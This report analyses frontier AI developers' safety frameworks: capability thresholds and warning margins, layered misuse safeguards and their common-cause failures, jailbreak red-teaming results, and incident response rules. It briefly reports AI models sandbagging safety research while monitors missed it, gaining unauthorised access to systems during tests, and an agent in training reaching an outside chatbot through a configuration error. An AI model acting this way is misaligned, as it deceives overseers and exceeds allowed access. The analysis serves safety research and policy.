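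The 2024 rule protects better against poor tests than a numerical buffer does, because a developer that knows its tests are weak has to act sooner. With a six-fold buffer, a bad test uses up the margin without anyone noticing. But the 2024 rule doesn't protect against weaknesses the developer doesn't know about, since a wrong result that the developer trusts also "rules out" the threshold.

Anthropic acted on this rule in May 2025, when it released Claude Opus 4 under ASL-3, the stricter of the two sets of safeguards it had defined. ASL-3 required layered defences against misuse and security strong enough to stop most non-state thieves. The company had not established that Opus 4 could significantly help people with basic technical training make biological or similar weapons, but it acted because it could no longer clearly rule this out, as it had for earlier models. In the same month, it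 slightly narrowed the ASL-3 security standard so that it no longer covered theft by sophisticated insiders.

On 10 February 2026, however, Anthropic announced that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed the AI research threshold, but added that confidently ruling this out was becoming increasingly difficult and required more subjective judgement than it would like. If the model had crossed the threshold, Anthropic would have had to make an affirmative case that it had dealt with the main risks from a model pursuing misaligned goals. Anthropic still published a sabotage risk report covering much the same risks, as it had promised to do for any model clearly more capable than Opus 4.5. The case also exposes a weakness in the policy's rule of treating a threshold as crossed when the company cannot rule it out, because the company itself decides how much doubt is acceptable. Two weeks after the announcement,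 Anthropic replaced the policy with version 3.0. Version 3.4 contains no such general rule.

OpenAI took a similar precaution with Astra, and later evidence supported it. On 7 August 2026, OpenAI announced that it could not rule out the Critical level for cybersecurity, a view it had reached only the night before, after several days of results. Its previous models had reached High at most.

OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) later reported that Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, which tests whether a model can turn known software flaws into working attacks. Astra might have seen those flaws in training, so OpenAI built a new test from 20 serious flaws disclosed more recently in V8, the Chrome browser's JavaScript engine. Astra did much better on it than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, and found and used two unreported flaws during the test. In expert-led trials, it also built complete attacks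 on a hardened browser and a hardened operating system.

On 1 September, OpenAI concluded that Astra met the Critical threshold. It had delayed parts of the model's development, partly because of a security incident in July, and now judged the new safeguards sufficient for release. Two days later it released the model as GPT-6 Astra, its first at the Critical level (OpenAI, *Safety overview*, 2026). It initially limited advanced cybersecurity work to a small group of testers.

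If OpenAI had waited for confirmation before acting, staff could have spent another 25 days working with Astra under weaker controls. However, Astra had probably already reached the Critical level, or come very close to it, when the company first expressed doubt, so the safeguards were probably not in place before the dangerous ability appeared. OpenAI came closer to that in June 2025, when it set out stronger safeguards and wider testing as its models approached the High threshold for biology.

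### Google DeepMind's alert thresholds

Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) still includes an early warning, but no longer attaches a six-fold buffer to it. The company sets an "alert threshold" to flag that a model might reach a Critical Capability Level, its term for a capability threshold, before the next full assessment. The alert can draw on expert judgement as well as test scores. Google DeepMind fully assesses a new frontier model before first releasing it, except for low-risk releases such as those to a few trusted testers. It reassesses a later version if meaningful new abilities could undermine the case for accepting the model's risks.

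If progress speeds up, the company may test more often or move its alerts. This defines the margin by its purpose, which is to give enough warning before the next assessment. That is reasonable, because a fixed buffer gives less warning when progress is faster, but it makes the margin hard to check. The alert rule specifies neither the size of the buffer nor a fixed interval between assessments, so outsiders have nothing to compare with the pace of progress.

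When a model reaches an alert threshold, Google DeepMind assesses how close it is to the critical level and draws up a response plan. Most plans will centre on safeguards. If the company judges the risk acceptable and the model still far from the critical level, the plan may instead include updating the alert threshold. Gemini 3.1 Pro reached the alert threshold for cybersecurity but not the critical level, according to ConductAtlas' *Gemini 3.1 Pro Model Card*. Once a model has reached an alert threshold, that threshold gives no new information about stronger successors, so the company has to reset it or rely on full assessments.

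Raising an alert threshold is sensible if the test was too easy, but a company that raises it every time a model reaches it will end up with no safety margin. Anthropic's 2023 policy also allowed the company to replace an overly cautious test, but before training could resume, Anthropic had to confirm that the model was not close to being dangerous and revise the published policy with its board's approval. Google DeepMind's rule does not require a public revision before further work continues.

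In April 2026, Google DeepMind added Tracked Capability Levels, lower thresholds that mark significant but not yet severe risks. One covers chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, and another covers stealth and situational awareness. A model reaches the latter when it understands its surroundings and can get around basic oversight well enough that, without further measures, the company "cannot rule out" that it will significantly undermine human control. The threshold itself therefore reverses the burden of proof. Reaching this level leads to periodic risk assessments, and to extra safeguards on internal use if an assessment finds the risk unacceptable.

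In *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, an outside reviewer called the tracked levels an improvement but objected that the framework still relies on internal judgement. Cybersecurity has no tracked level, so the alert is the only formal warning before the critical level in that domain. Google DeepMind (2025) also says that it applies some safeguards before models reach critical levels, as part of its normal development process, which is also a margin, though its size is unknown.

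### False alarms and late alarms

Moving an alarm earlier makes late alarms rarer and false alarms more common. Let p be the probability that a model has crossed a threshold, C the cost of acting when it has not, and L the loss from failing to act when it has. Acting is the better choice on average when

p × L > (1 − p) × C

or, rearranged, when

p > C / (C + L)

If a late alarm does 99 times as much harm as a false one, the developer should act once the probability that a model has crossed the threshold reaches 1%. The ratio could be far higher for a catastrophe, which is a strong argument for acting whenever the developer can't rule out a crossing. But no test can bring the probability down to zero, so the developer has to decide how small a probability counts as "ruled out". Anthropic's 2024 policy required the company to show that a crossing was unlikely but gave no figure.

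False alarms can do considerable harm. OpenAI warned that Astra's safeguards could slow or stop legitimate work, including defensive security and long-running tasks that have no obvious connection to hacking. In cybersecurity, part of the harm is to safety, because flaws stay open longer when defenders cannot use the best tools to find them.

A false alarm does much of its harm to the developer, by delaying products and annoying customers, whereas a late alarm would mostly harm other people. A developer that considers only the harm to itself will therefore set its alarms to go off too late.

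Competition makes safety margins even harder to maintain. Anthropic argues that if one developer pauses while others continue without strong protections, the least careful companies will set the pace and the world may end up less safe. It gives this as its reason for no longer promising to follow its industry-wide recommendations regardless of what other developers do. The argument is strongest against long pauses and much weaker against early tests, tighter internal security or monitoring, which put a company at far less of a competitive disadvantage.

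That suggests matching the response to the strength of the evidence, with less demanding measures early and more demanding ones later. Anthropic did something like this in 2024 with a checkpoint for AI research, which was the ability to handle a wide range of software tasks that would take a person two to eight hours. The company considered the full threshold ruled out for any model that fell short of this checkpoint. When a model reached it, Anthropic would test for the full threshold and specify the required safeguards in more detail. It also aimed to have its stronger security standard in place, or nearly so, by then. A false alarm at this stage would have led to some testing and early investment in security, but would not have forced a halt.

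### When ability jumps or has no unit

All of these margins work best when ability rises gradually. If an attack has ten steps that must all succeed, a model that completes each step 70% of the time will complete the whole attack about 3% of the time. At 90% per step, it will succeed about 35% of the time. A developer that tests only complete attacks would therefore have little warning before steady improvement on the steps made success common. Testing the steps separately would reveal the progress earlier, provided that the testers knew which steps mattered.

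Most capability thresholds also have no natural unit. A threshold such as "significantly help" a novice to make a weapon is defined in words, so being six-fold below it has no obvious meaning. Effective compute provided a number, but it measures general capability, and a model trained heavily on security work may improve at hacking much faster than it improves overall. In 2024, Anthropic planned to narrow this gap by measuring effective compute on relevant material such as code and science. It had no metric for progress made after training, so it still counted that in months.

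When a capability has no unit of measurement, a developer can build a margin from abilities it expects to appear before the dangerous one, such as the software tasks in Anthropic's checkpoint. This works only if the abilities appear in the expected order. A model that acquired the dangerous ability without the earlier ones would not trigger a warning.

Time may be the most useful measure of a safety margin, because it can be compared with how long safeguards take to build. OpenAI released Astra just under four weeks after first publicly expressing doubt about it, but it had been strengthening its cyber safeguards since February, when it released the first model it treated as High in that field. A developer starting from scratch would probably need much longer. If its safeguards take six months to build and its warning comes two months before a model reaches the threshold, it will have to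 halt for four months or continue without adequate protection.

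## Overlapping safeguards and the ways they fail together

An early warning helps only if the safeguards it triggers work, and no safeguard works every time. Developers therefore use several layers of safeguards, an approach called defence in depth, but the extra layers help less if they fail for the same reasons.

### What each layer catches

In October 2024, Anthropic published a non-binding plan for four layers of protection against misuse, mainly for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Access controls would determine who could use a version of the model with adjusted safeguards. Real-time classifiers, AI models trained to recognise dangerous content, would screen each request and reply and block the dangerous ones. Slower classifiers would recheck replies afterwards. The last layer would be finding jailbreaks, or ways around the safeguards, and fixing the weaknesses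 they exposed.

Anthropic had a version of this in place by May 2025, when it released Claude Opus 4. Its *AI Safety Level 3 Deployment Safeguards Report* (2025) also counts training the model to refuse harmful requests as a layer. The company hired firms to watch public forums and black markets for jailbreaks, and offered bounties of up to $26,000 for reporting jailbreaks that worked across a whole field.

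| Layer | What it can stop | What can get past it |
|---|---|---|
| Access limits | People who fail the vetting | An impostor, or someone with a stolen key |
| Trained refusals | Openly harmful requests | Jailbreaks |
| Real-time filters | Dangerous content, even if the model has agreed to help | Content that looks harmless to a fast classifier |
| Later monitoring | Continued misuse that the filters missed | A user who needed only one answer |
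| Security | Theft of the model | Misuse by people with ordinary access |

Monitoring done after the model replies can use larger and slower classifiers because no user is waiting. By then the user already has the answer, but Anthropic expects that a novice trying to build a weapon would need dozens of answers over weeks or months, so catching the novice late could still stop the project. Security matters because a thief with a copy of the model could run it without any filters or monitoring.

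OpenAI groups its safeguards under the three claims that its Preparedness Framework allows. The first group, refusal training and the removal of dangerous knowledge from training data, aims to keep users from getting dangerous help. The second is monitoring, which consists of automated filters, human investigators and account bans. The third uses identity checks and usage limits to restrict access to people the company trusts.

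A claim may rest on several measures, but OpenAI needs only one claim for each route to harm, so it could rely on monitoring alone for one route and still comply. Its security rules are stricter and require layered defences, among other practices, for any model that reaches the High threshold.

### Overlap in testing

Developers also use overlapping methods to find out what a model can do. Automated tests are cheap enough to run on every model, but they measure the danger only indirectly. Experts can follow up odd results and adapt their approach. Outside evaluators bring different methods and have less to gain from a reassuring result.

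Anthropic's *Strengthening our safeguards through collaboration with US CAISI and UK AISI* describes giving American and British government testers prototypes of the company's safeguards before launch, along with versions of its models that ranged from unprotected to fully protected. Comparing these versions shows whether a tester failed to get dangerous help because the safeguards worked or because the model didn't know the answer.

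The order of the tests can remove some of this overlap. If no score in OpenAI's automated tests reaches its preset level, the Safety Advisory Group may stop there, and the expert trials that could have exposed a mistake never take place. OpenAI plans periodic deeper studies to check that its automated tests are sound, but between studies the tests could still underestimate a particular model's capabilities.

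### The arithmetic of layers

Suppose a developer has three layers and each misses 10% of dangerous requests. If the misses are independent, the share that gets past all three is

0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.001

or 0.1%. Independence here means that a request that has fooled one layer is no more likely than any other to fool the next.

Reliability engineers have long known that backup systems tend to fail together, and one of their simplest tools for this is the beta-factor model. It assumes that a fraction β of each layer's failures are common-cause failures, in which a single event or weakness defeats every layer at once. The remaining failures are independent. If each of n layers misses a share q of dangerous requests, the share that gets through is approximately

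βq + ((1 − β)q)^n

With three layers, a 10% miss rate and a β of 10%, this gives

0.01 + 0.09^3 ≈ 0.011

About 1.1% of dangerous requests now get through, almost 11 times as many as if the layers failed independently, even though no individual layer has become worse.

| Share of misses with a common cause (β) | Gets past three layers | Gets past four layers |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0.10% | 0.01% |
| 1% | 0.20% | 0.11% |
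| 10% | 1.07% | 1.01% |
| 50% | 5.01% | 5.00% |

When β is 10%, adding a fourth layer achieves very little. Halving β would lower the three-layer figure to 0.59%, so a developer in this position should make its layers less alike before adding more.

The 10% figure is only an illustration, and the model is crude. A real weakness may defeat two layers and leave the third intact. The model also treats requests as random draws, but an attacker keeps searching for something that works and can then reuse it. Even an attacker who sent requests at random would have a 50% chance of succeeding within about 65 attempts if 1.07% of requests got through, compared with about 700 attempts if 0.1% did.

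Repetition can help the defender too. A monitor that catches only 10% of harmful exchanges has a 96% chance of catching at least one of thirty, again assuming independence. But if the user has found a disguise that fools the monitor every time, it will miss all thirty.

### Where common causes come from

Safeguards built from similar models are likely to have similar blind spots. Anthropic's real-time classifiers are large language models, and its 2024 plan suggested that Claude models could do the later monitoring. A disguised request that gets past one language model has a fair chance of getting past another trained on much the same text.

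Shared data can have the same effect. Anthropic planned to update its filters with examples from its monitoring, bounties and red-teaming (attacking a system to find its weaknesses). This makes the filters better against attacks that somebody has already found, but any kind of attack that nobody on the red team thought of will be missing from the examples that all the layers learn from.

A mistaken threat model could defeat most of the layers at once. Anthropic built its classifiers around particular routes to a weapon, and acknowledged that its protection was weaker against other routes and against projects that need only a little help. If its experts chose the wrong routes, the filters and monitors might all miss a dangerous request because none was designed to detect it.

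The AI model itself can cause several safeguards to fail together. OpenAI warns in its framework that a model with advanced hacking skills and long-range autonomy could get around the company's sandboxes and monitoring, and so compromise its ability to "track and mitigate all other risks". A model can also cause layers of assessment to fail together. Kovacs (2026), in *OpenAI Finds GPT-6 Astra Quietly Holding Back on Internal Red-Teaming, Exploit Tasks*, reported that GPT-6 Astra underperformed on safety research tasks and that OpenAI's monitors mostly missed it.

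Safeguards can fail without an attacker. Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report disclosed that its biological weapons classifiers had been off for 133 million exchanges with contractors over 11 months, as The Next Web reported in *Anthropic Risk Report: 11 months without bio classifiers* (2026). In its 2025 safeguards report, Anthropic had said that it would consider a period without output classifiers somewhat worse than one in which a general jailbreak was available, and that it expected such periods to be rare. Contractors are a much smaller group than the public, which limits the danger, but estimates of the combined protection from several layers assume that every layer is switched on. Developers also remove layers on purpose. Claude models gained unauthorised access to real systems during security tests while running without cyber safeguards, according to Anthropic's *Improving our alignment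 and security efforts* (2026).

One remedy is to build layers that work in different ways. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (2026), by researchers at Anthropic, combines classifiers applied to the conversation with linear probes, which are very simple classifiers applied to the model's internal activity. Rewording a request to disguise it may not change how the model represents the subject internally. The researchers report that the combination was harder to defeat and took less compute to run. This approach would not fix a mistaken threat model, because someone still has to decide which subjects the probes should detect.

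### How well the layers have held

Most of the published evidence concerns Anthropic's real-time classifiers, so it measures one layer much better than it measures the whole system. The testers usually looked for a universal jailbreak, a strategy that works across most questions in a field.

In the first large study, 405 invited testers spent an estimated 3,000 hours or more on an early version. None found a universal jailbreak that drew out answers roughly as detailed as an unprotected model's. Anthropic then opened a public challenge with eight questions about chemical weapons. Of the 339 people who got past the classifiers on the first question, only four answered all eight. Those four each needed at least 33 hours and averaged 50.

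These results are encouraging if a would-be attacker needs many answers, but poor if one is enough, since 339 people succeeded on the first question. The case for the classifiers therefore depends heavily on Anthropic's assumption that making a weapon takes sustained help.

Anthropic also found that the jailbroken answers were, on average, less detailed than an unprotected model's on seven of the eight questions and scored slightly higher on the other question. The company noted that participants moved on as soon as an answer passed, so some could probably have got more detail by persisting.

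Anthropic later released different classifiers from those in the challenge. The released ones were smaller, and Anthropic designed them to block fewer harmless requests. Either change could make them easier to defeat. However, the release candidate blocked 98.3% of a set of successful attacks from earlier bounty testing, compared with 93.1% for a previous system that had withstood thousands of hours of attack. This is good evidence about known attacks but weaker evidence about new ones.

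By January 2026, the combined system in *Constitutional Classifiers++* had been through more than 1,700 hours of red-teaming. No attack got it to answer all eight target questions with a level of detail comparable to an unprotected model's.

All of these tests measured what people could do. In 2026, Anthropic set out to develop an internal method of finding jailbreaks that could match or exceed everything its bounty participants had found collectively (*Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates*, 2026). It wanted to prepare for more sophisticated attackers than its bounties could simulate, eventually including states with large teams. Its deadline was January 2027, and it finished in October 2026.

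Anthropic compared its automated system with the best human submissions to bounties held between April and September. Across 24 combinations of eight challenges and three generations of biological weapons classifiers, the automated system did better in 23 and equally well in the other (Radar Digital, *Anthropic outperforms humans in 23 of 24 safety tests*, 2026). It took 24 to 48 hours, while the bounties had stayed open for weeks or months.

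In November, Anthropic published more results for the system, which it built on Claude and calls Anvil. According to 智东西's *Anthropic新AI红客来了！只用人类1/235的请求量，就找到严重漏洞* (2026), a Chinese news report, people in one of the biology bounties had spent 430 hours over more than seven weeks and found a severe jailbreak for one of the eight questions and weaker ones for three others. Anvil also got past the cyber safeguards in all 24 combinations of task and model that Anthropic tried, taking between half an hour and three and a half hours for each. In a test of information security, it needed 435 requests to find a first substantial leak, while human experts needed roughly 102,200.

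The bounty results had made the classifiers look stronger than they were. The testers had underestimated the attacker, just as weak elicitation in a capability test underestimates the model. A hundred hours of failed human attacks is now weak evidence that a filter would resist a good automated attacker.

However, the October comparison covered only the classifier guards. An outsider running a similar system would also have to avoid account bans and later monitoring, and the comparison did not measure how often those would have caught it. Anthropic can use what Anvil finds to repair the filters before someone else finds the same weakness.

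In September 2026, Anthropic said it had blocked scientists who were using Claude in ways that could support biological weapons development, according to CBS News' *Anthropic says it disrupted scientists using Claude AI for possible biological weapons* (2026). The safeguards evidently catch some people, but nobody can calculate a miss rate from real cases like this without knowing how many others got through.

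### How developers decide that the layers are enough

OpenAI bases the decision on a Safeguards Report, which matches safeguards to each route to harm. For every safeguard, staff choose a measure of how well it works and a level it has to reach. For refusals, they might track the resources a red team needs to find a jailbreak. For monitoring, they might time how quickly the company fixes a known jailbreak, and for access limits, they might count the accounts a tester can create without detection.

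OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) describes the company's safeguards reports as consistent with its "principle of defense in depth". Each report must note any limitations in its evidence. The Safety Advisory Group can then recommend release, ask for more evidence or find the safeguards insufficient.

OpenAI does not require evidence that the layers fail independently. It adopted this safeguard-by-safeguard approach in 2025 to replace what it called the "flawed" practice of rerunning capability tests on a model with its safeguards on. The old practice was weak because a model that refuses an ordinary test question may still answer a disguised one. But testing each safeguard separately can't reveal a common cause of failure. Finding one requires attacking the whole system. OpenAI also expects to reuse many safeguards from one deployment to the next with little new testing,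 so an undiscovered weakness could affect several products at once.

OpenAI's newer Frontier Governance Framework requires the company to record why it considers a risk acceptable and which foreseeable conditions might invalidate that judgement. An obvious condition to include would be a finding that two layers of safeguards share a weakness, but OpenAI does not list it in its rules for accepting remaining risk.

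Anthropic's policy came closer in 2025 by requiring a series of layers, "each designed to catch misuse attempts that might pass through previous barriers". This is the right idea, because a later layer should be judged by how it performs on requests that got past the earlier ones. However, the policy required only that Anthropic design the layers this way. In its safeguards report, the company met the requirement by listing its layers. It judged the whole system by whether the safeguards put significant obstacles in the most likely paths to harm, which is a largely qualitative standard. Anthropic replaced that policy in February 2026.

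A developer could measure the overlap fairly easily. Suppose a filter misses 10% of attacks and a monitor, tested separately, also misses 10%. The developer takes the attacks that beat the filter, runs them past the monitor and finds that it misses 60% of them. The two layers together then let through

0.1 × 0.6 = 0.06

or 6% of attacks, where independence would have predicted 1%. Full independence isn't necessary, provided that the developer uses the 6% in its decisions.

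In 2025, Anthropic said it would run a very similar test, using its monitoring classifiers on its bounty systems to see how well they spotted people getting past the filters. Its safeguards report does not include a figure for this. Anvil's successful attacks would now be very well suited to the same test.

### Costs and false confidence

Every filter sometimes blocks a harmless request, and these errors add up across layers. Three filters that each wrongly block 1% of requests will together wrongly block almost 3%, unless they tend to block the same ones. Developers face a trade-off, because filters that differ enough to catch one another's misses will probably also block different harmless requests.

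Classifiers can refuse few requests on average. The system in *Constitutional Classifiers++* refused 0.05% of real traffic, or one request in 2,000. The rate can be much higher for people who work in biology. When Anthropic retrained an earlier classifier on new attacks, the share of harmless questions it blocked in a set of advanced biology questions rose from 17.9% to 21.5%. The company thought that more examples of harmless biology could probably lower that share.

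Running a classifier on every exchange also takes computation, but Anthropic's researchers cut the amount by a factor of 40 compared with their baseline classifier, so this objection is much weaker than it was. Complexity may be the harder problem, because each new product or group of users needs its own combination of layers, and one can easily be left out, as happened with the contractor exchanges.

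Developers can spare legitimate experts some of these refusals by vetting them and then relaxing the filters. In October 2026, Anthropic expanded a programme that gives vetted security professionals its most powerful models with fewer safeguards, according to Claims Journal's *Anthropic Opens Its Most Powerful AI Models to More Security Teams* (2026). For those users, protection depends more on the vetting and on nobody stealing their credentials. Anthropic recognised in 2025 that vetting could fail and credentials could be stolen, and it relied on continued monitoring and security requirements to limit both risks.

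A more general objection is that many layers create false confidence. Each team may assume that another layer will catch what its own misses, and a long list of safeguards can look convincing even if they all depend on the same classifier. The reply is that extra layers still help. In the beta-factor example, three imperfectly independent layers let through 1.1% of dangerous requests, compared with 10% for one layer alone.

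That reply is right for a model the developer would have released anyway, but layers also affect which models a developer is willing to release. If a developer would accept a miss rate of 0.1% but not 1%, and it multiplies the miss rates of three tests as though they were independent, it may release a model it would otherwise have held back. In that case the layers have increased the risk, because without them the developer would not have released the model. A developer can avoid this by assuming substantial overlap until it has measured how often its layers fail together.

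## What frameworks commit a developer to do when a safeguard fails after release

Several layers of safeguards can fail together when a model is already in public use. The developer then has to notice the failure, judge how serious it is, contain it, notify the authorities, reassess the model and decide when to restore normal service. Frameworks are generally much vaguer about these steps than about pre-release tests.

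With a fixed trigger, a company commits in advance to take a stated action if a stated failure occurs. For example, it could promise to limit detailed biology answers to vetted users if a jailbreak that works across biology questions stays unfixed for 24 hours. An outsider with the company's records could check whether it had kept that promise. Most frameworks instead promise a review, which a company can complete without changing anything.

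Fixed triggers have drawbacks. An attacker who knows the rule could break a safeguard on purpose to force a service offline, and a sudden withdrawal hurts people who rely on the model, including security teams. These are good reasons to make the automatic steps mild and leave the drastic ones to judgement, but they don't justify having no triggers.

### Noticing the failure and judging its severity

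The harm that can result from a failed safeguard depends on how long the company takes to detect the failure, decide what to do and do it. Detection can easily take the longest. Anthropic's biological weapons classifiers were off for contractors for 11 months, so even an instant response at the end would have come far too late.

OpenAI's Frontier Governance Framework lists several ways the company may learn of an incident, including automated monitoring, staff, users, regulators and the press. An internal document, the AI Safety Incident Response Plan, sets out how staff should decide whether an event counts as a safety incident, how severe it is and which teams to notify. The published framework does not include the severity levels, so outsiders cannot tell how bad a failure must be before senior people hear of it.

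Anthropic commits to keep looking for jailbreaks through red-teaming, bounties and threat intelligence. Its staff can report suspected breaches of the Responsible Scaling Policy, anonymously if they wish. Anthropic must investigate these reports promptly and take proportionate corrective action if they prove correct. If a breach also involves a material safety risk, Anthropic must promptly notify its board, and it may tell the public. But a new jailbreak can defeat a filter without any breach of the policy, and then the duties to investigate, correct and notify don't apply.

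OpenAI's new monitoring adds about 20% in computing overhead, according to *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026). A company under commercial pressure could save a lot of money by monitoring less, which is a reason for a framework to specify how much of a model's use the company will monitor.

### Who can restrict or withdraw a model

A developer that hosts its own model can respond by patching a filter, switching off a feature such as web browsing, suspending accounts, going back to an earlier model or withdrawing the model altogether.

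OpenAI's response teams investigate an incident and, "if necessary", act to contain it. The company sets no deadline for this and names no failure that would oblige it to withdraw a model. It promises not to deploy a model whose remaining risk exceeds acceptable levels unless it adds sufficient safeguards. That rule would be a strong basis for withdrawal if it also applied to models already in use, but OpenAI does not explicitly say that it does.

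Anthropic's policy has no procedure for withdrawing a model. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer make the final deployment decisions when they approve a Risk Report. Anthropic says it "would strongly consider pausing" development or deployment to make its models safer. But it commits to delaying only in certain situations that depend on its competitors, such as when it has a highly capable model and clear evidence that nobody else will soon have one.

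Anthropic deals with its legal duties in documents separate from its Responsible Scaling Policy. Its Frontier Compliance Framework, published in December 2025 for California's SB 53, describes how it would respond to a safety incident, as Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Reveals California AI Safety Law Compliance Plan* (2025) reported. Someone who read only the Responsible Scaling Policy would underestimate how much Anthropic has planned.

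Google DeepMind's 2025 framework provides for updating a model's safety case, the written argument that its risks are acceptable, after release. The company may then change the safeguards too. Microsoft's February 2025 framework is worded more firmly. If the company finds a risk it cannot sufficiently mitigate, it will pause development and deployment until it can, though Microsoft itself judges what is sufficient.

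xAI's framework of August 2025 comes closest to a response plan. If the company learned of an imminent threat of a seriously harmful event, it might notify law enforcement, cut off the accounts involved and temporarily shut down a system whose continued running would make a catastrophe materially more likely. These conditions and actions are concrete, but xAI presents them as steps it might take.

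| Developer and date of text | Main step after a failure | Promise or option | Who decides | Time limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, July 2026 | Investigate reported breaches of the policy and correct them | Promise | Chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer, for deployment | "Promptly" |
| OpenAI, May 2026 | Investigate incidents and contain them if necessary | Promise to investigate, discretion over containment | Response teams | Legal reporting deadlines only |
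| Google DeepMind, 2025 | Update the safety case, and possibly the safeguards | Review promised, new safeguards optional | Internal governance bodies | None stated |
| Microsoft, February 2025 | Pause if it cannot sufficiently mitigate a risk | Promise that depends on its own judgement | Executive officers or their delegates | None stated |
| xAI, August 2025 | Cut off accounts or shut the system down temporarily | Option | The company | None stated for a shutdown |

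Companies could commit to more without predicting what will go wrong. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Survey Responses* (2025) includes a question about emergency preparations. The possible answers include having successfully tested, within the past year, a global return to an earlier model within 12 hours; having tested rapid restrictions on what a model can do; and having a written emergency plan with an activation threshold, a named incident commander and a round-the-clock duty roster. If a framework included these measures, people would still decide whether to act, but an outsider could check that they were ready to do so.

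### What companies have managed to do

In April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o that made the model flatter its users excessively. OpenAI began rolling the update back three days later. The rollback took about 24 hours, twice the Future of Life Institute's 12-hour mark, though the company was not dealing with a catastrophic risk and may have had less reason to hurry. The case shows that a developer can replace a widely used model within about a day of deciding to.

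A developer can also withdraw a model entirely. On 12 June 2026, the US Commerce Department used export controls to force Anthropic to withdraw its two most advanced models, which returned on 1 July (Lawfare, *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System*, 2026). The episode is good evidence that a leading developer can take its best models out of service for 19 days and then restore them. But because the withdrawal resulted from a government order rather than Anthropic's own framework, it is no evidence that Anthropic would choose to do the same after a safeguard failed, when the lost revenue would be a reason to wait.

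The fastest published response times are for models that OpenAI has not yet released. EconoTimes' *OpenAI tightens model safeguards after security incident* (2026) reports that OpenAI's Control Room, a central system for managing research jobs, can stop a research model's output within 35 seconds of an instruction. Output from frontier research models also stops if the Control Room becomes unavailable, so they do not keep running when it cannot stop them.

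日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026), a Japanese news article, reports that OpenAI's stop function works in the computing system that runs the models, so it doesn't depend on researchers building one into their own programs. The remaining delay comes from temporarily stored permission checks, and OpenAI is trying to reduce it to zero.

A fast shutdown mechanism is of little use if people take hours to decide to use it. On 20 September 2026, an agent in training used a configuration error to send questions to an outside chatbot. 日本時事新聞 reports that OpenAI's monitors detected this within 15 minutes and that a person began reviewing it three minutes later. OpenAI stopped the job after two and a half hours. Most of that time passed after the human review began, so cutting the technical delay to 35 seconds would have saved little time.

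OpenAI now pauses the work automatically if a monitor detects that a research model has reached the internet. This fixed trigger removes the slowest step. A similar trigger for released models would be harder to design, because they are often meant to use the internet. A public service could still have narrower triggers, such as one that switches off web access for everyone if a monitor finds the model breaking into other systems.

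### Legal deadlines for reporting

SB 53 requires developers to report a "critical safety incident" to California's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious physical injury, they have 24 hours (Goodwin, *California moves to regulate frontier AI with a focus on catastrophic risk*, 2025). The 15-day duty applies to any frontier developer, including those whose revenue is too low for the law to require a framework.

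Few failures meet the definition. Three of the four kinds of incident require actual harm, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *California enacts AI frontier model disclosure law* (2025). The first is unauthorised access to, or theft or modification of, a model's weights that leads to death or injury. Weights are the numbers that make up a trained model, so anyone who has them can run it. The second is harm from a catastrophic risk that has materialised, and the third is loss of control of a model, resulting in death or injury. The fourth is a model deceiving its developer to get around controls or monitoring, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk. Deception during a test designed to elicit it does not count.

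The EU Code of Practice sets more deadlines and covers more kinds of harm. The deadlines run from when a company becomes aware that its model was involved, and they apply in all but exceptional circumstances.

| Rules | What happened | First report due within |
|---|---|---|
| SB 53 | Critical safety incident that poses an imminent risk of death or serious physical injury | 24 hours |
| SB 53 | Any other critical safety incident | 15 days |
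| EU Code | Serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days |
| EU Code | Serious cybersecurity breach, including theft of a model's weights | 5 days |
| EU Code | A death | 10 days |
| EU Code | Serious harm to health, property or the environment, or a breach of laws protecting fundamental rights | 15 days |

Companies that sign the Code also commit to updating the authorities at least every four weeks while an incident is unresolved, and to sending a final report within 60 days of resolving it.

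Both sets of rules mainly cover harm that has already happened. If a biology filter failed for a month and nobody used the gap to hurt anyone, neither set would normally require an incident report. Unusual model behaviour can also fall outside them. When OpenAI confirmed an incident involving a German wiki in September 2026, the Code had no deadline for that kind of event, according to *OpenAI confirms the wiki incident and promises a disclosure framework within weeks* (Constantin, 2026).

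The Californian reports may also contain little detail. According to Goodwin, they must include the date, the reasons the incident qualifies, a short plain description and whether it involved internal use of a model. A company does not have to explain which safeguards failed or what it will do next. The reports are exempt from public-records laws, and the state publishes only a yearly anonymised summary, according to *What SB 53, California's new AI law, does*. Confidentiality probably makes companies more candid, but it may also keep other developers from learning of a weakness they share.

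Some companies plan to disclose more than the law requires. In its 2025 framework, Google DeepMind aims to share information with governments if a model reaches a critical capability level and poses an unmitigated, material risk to public safety. According to Fried and Sabin's *OpenAI discloses six new safety incidents* (2026), OpenAI disclosed six incidents in September 2026 and began introducing a new process for reporting safety issues internally.

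### Reassessment and return to service

After an incident, OpenAI looks for the root cause and takes steps to fix it, but a written retrospective is optional. It has a firmer duty to reassess models under the EU's AI Act. If it has reasonable grounds to believe that the basis for accepting a model's risk has been materially undermined, for example by a serious incident, it must reassess the risk and update its Model Report, the document that records its safety assessment. This is one of the clearest duties to reassess in any of these texts, although OpenAI decides what counts as material.

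If Anthropic departs from the safeguards it described in a Risk Report, it must track and report any noteworthy departures, generally in a later Risk Report. These reports come out every three to six months and may describe conditions up to 30 days before publication. A lapse that began just after one report's cut-off date might therefore not become public for about seven months. Anthropic does not have to publish a separate analysis sooner when a safeguard fails on an existing model.

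The frameworks say very little about when a restricted model may return to full service. A rule could follow the example of OpenAI's response to the September incident, when the company kept training and evaluation of its most capable models paused until 1 October while it investigated the cause and added blocks to two independent layers. After a serious failure in public use, a framework could similarly require the company to find the cause, fix it and test the repaired system against attacks before resuming service. Without such a rule, a company could restore a profitable model as soon as the publicized jailbreak stops working.

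### Downloadable weights cannot be recalled

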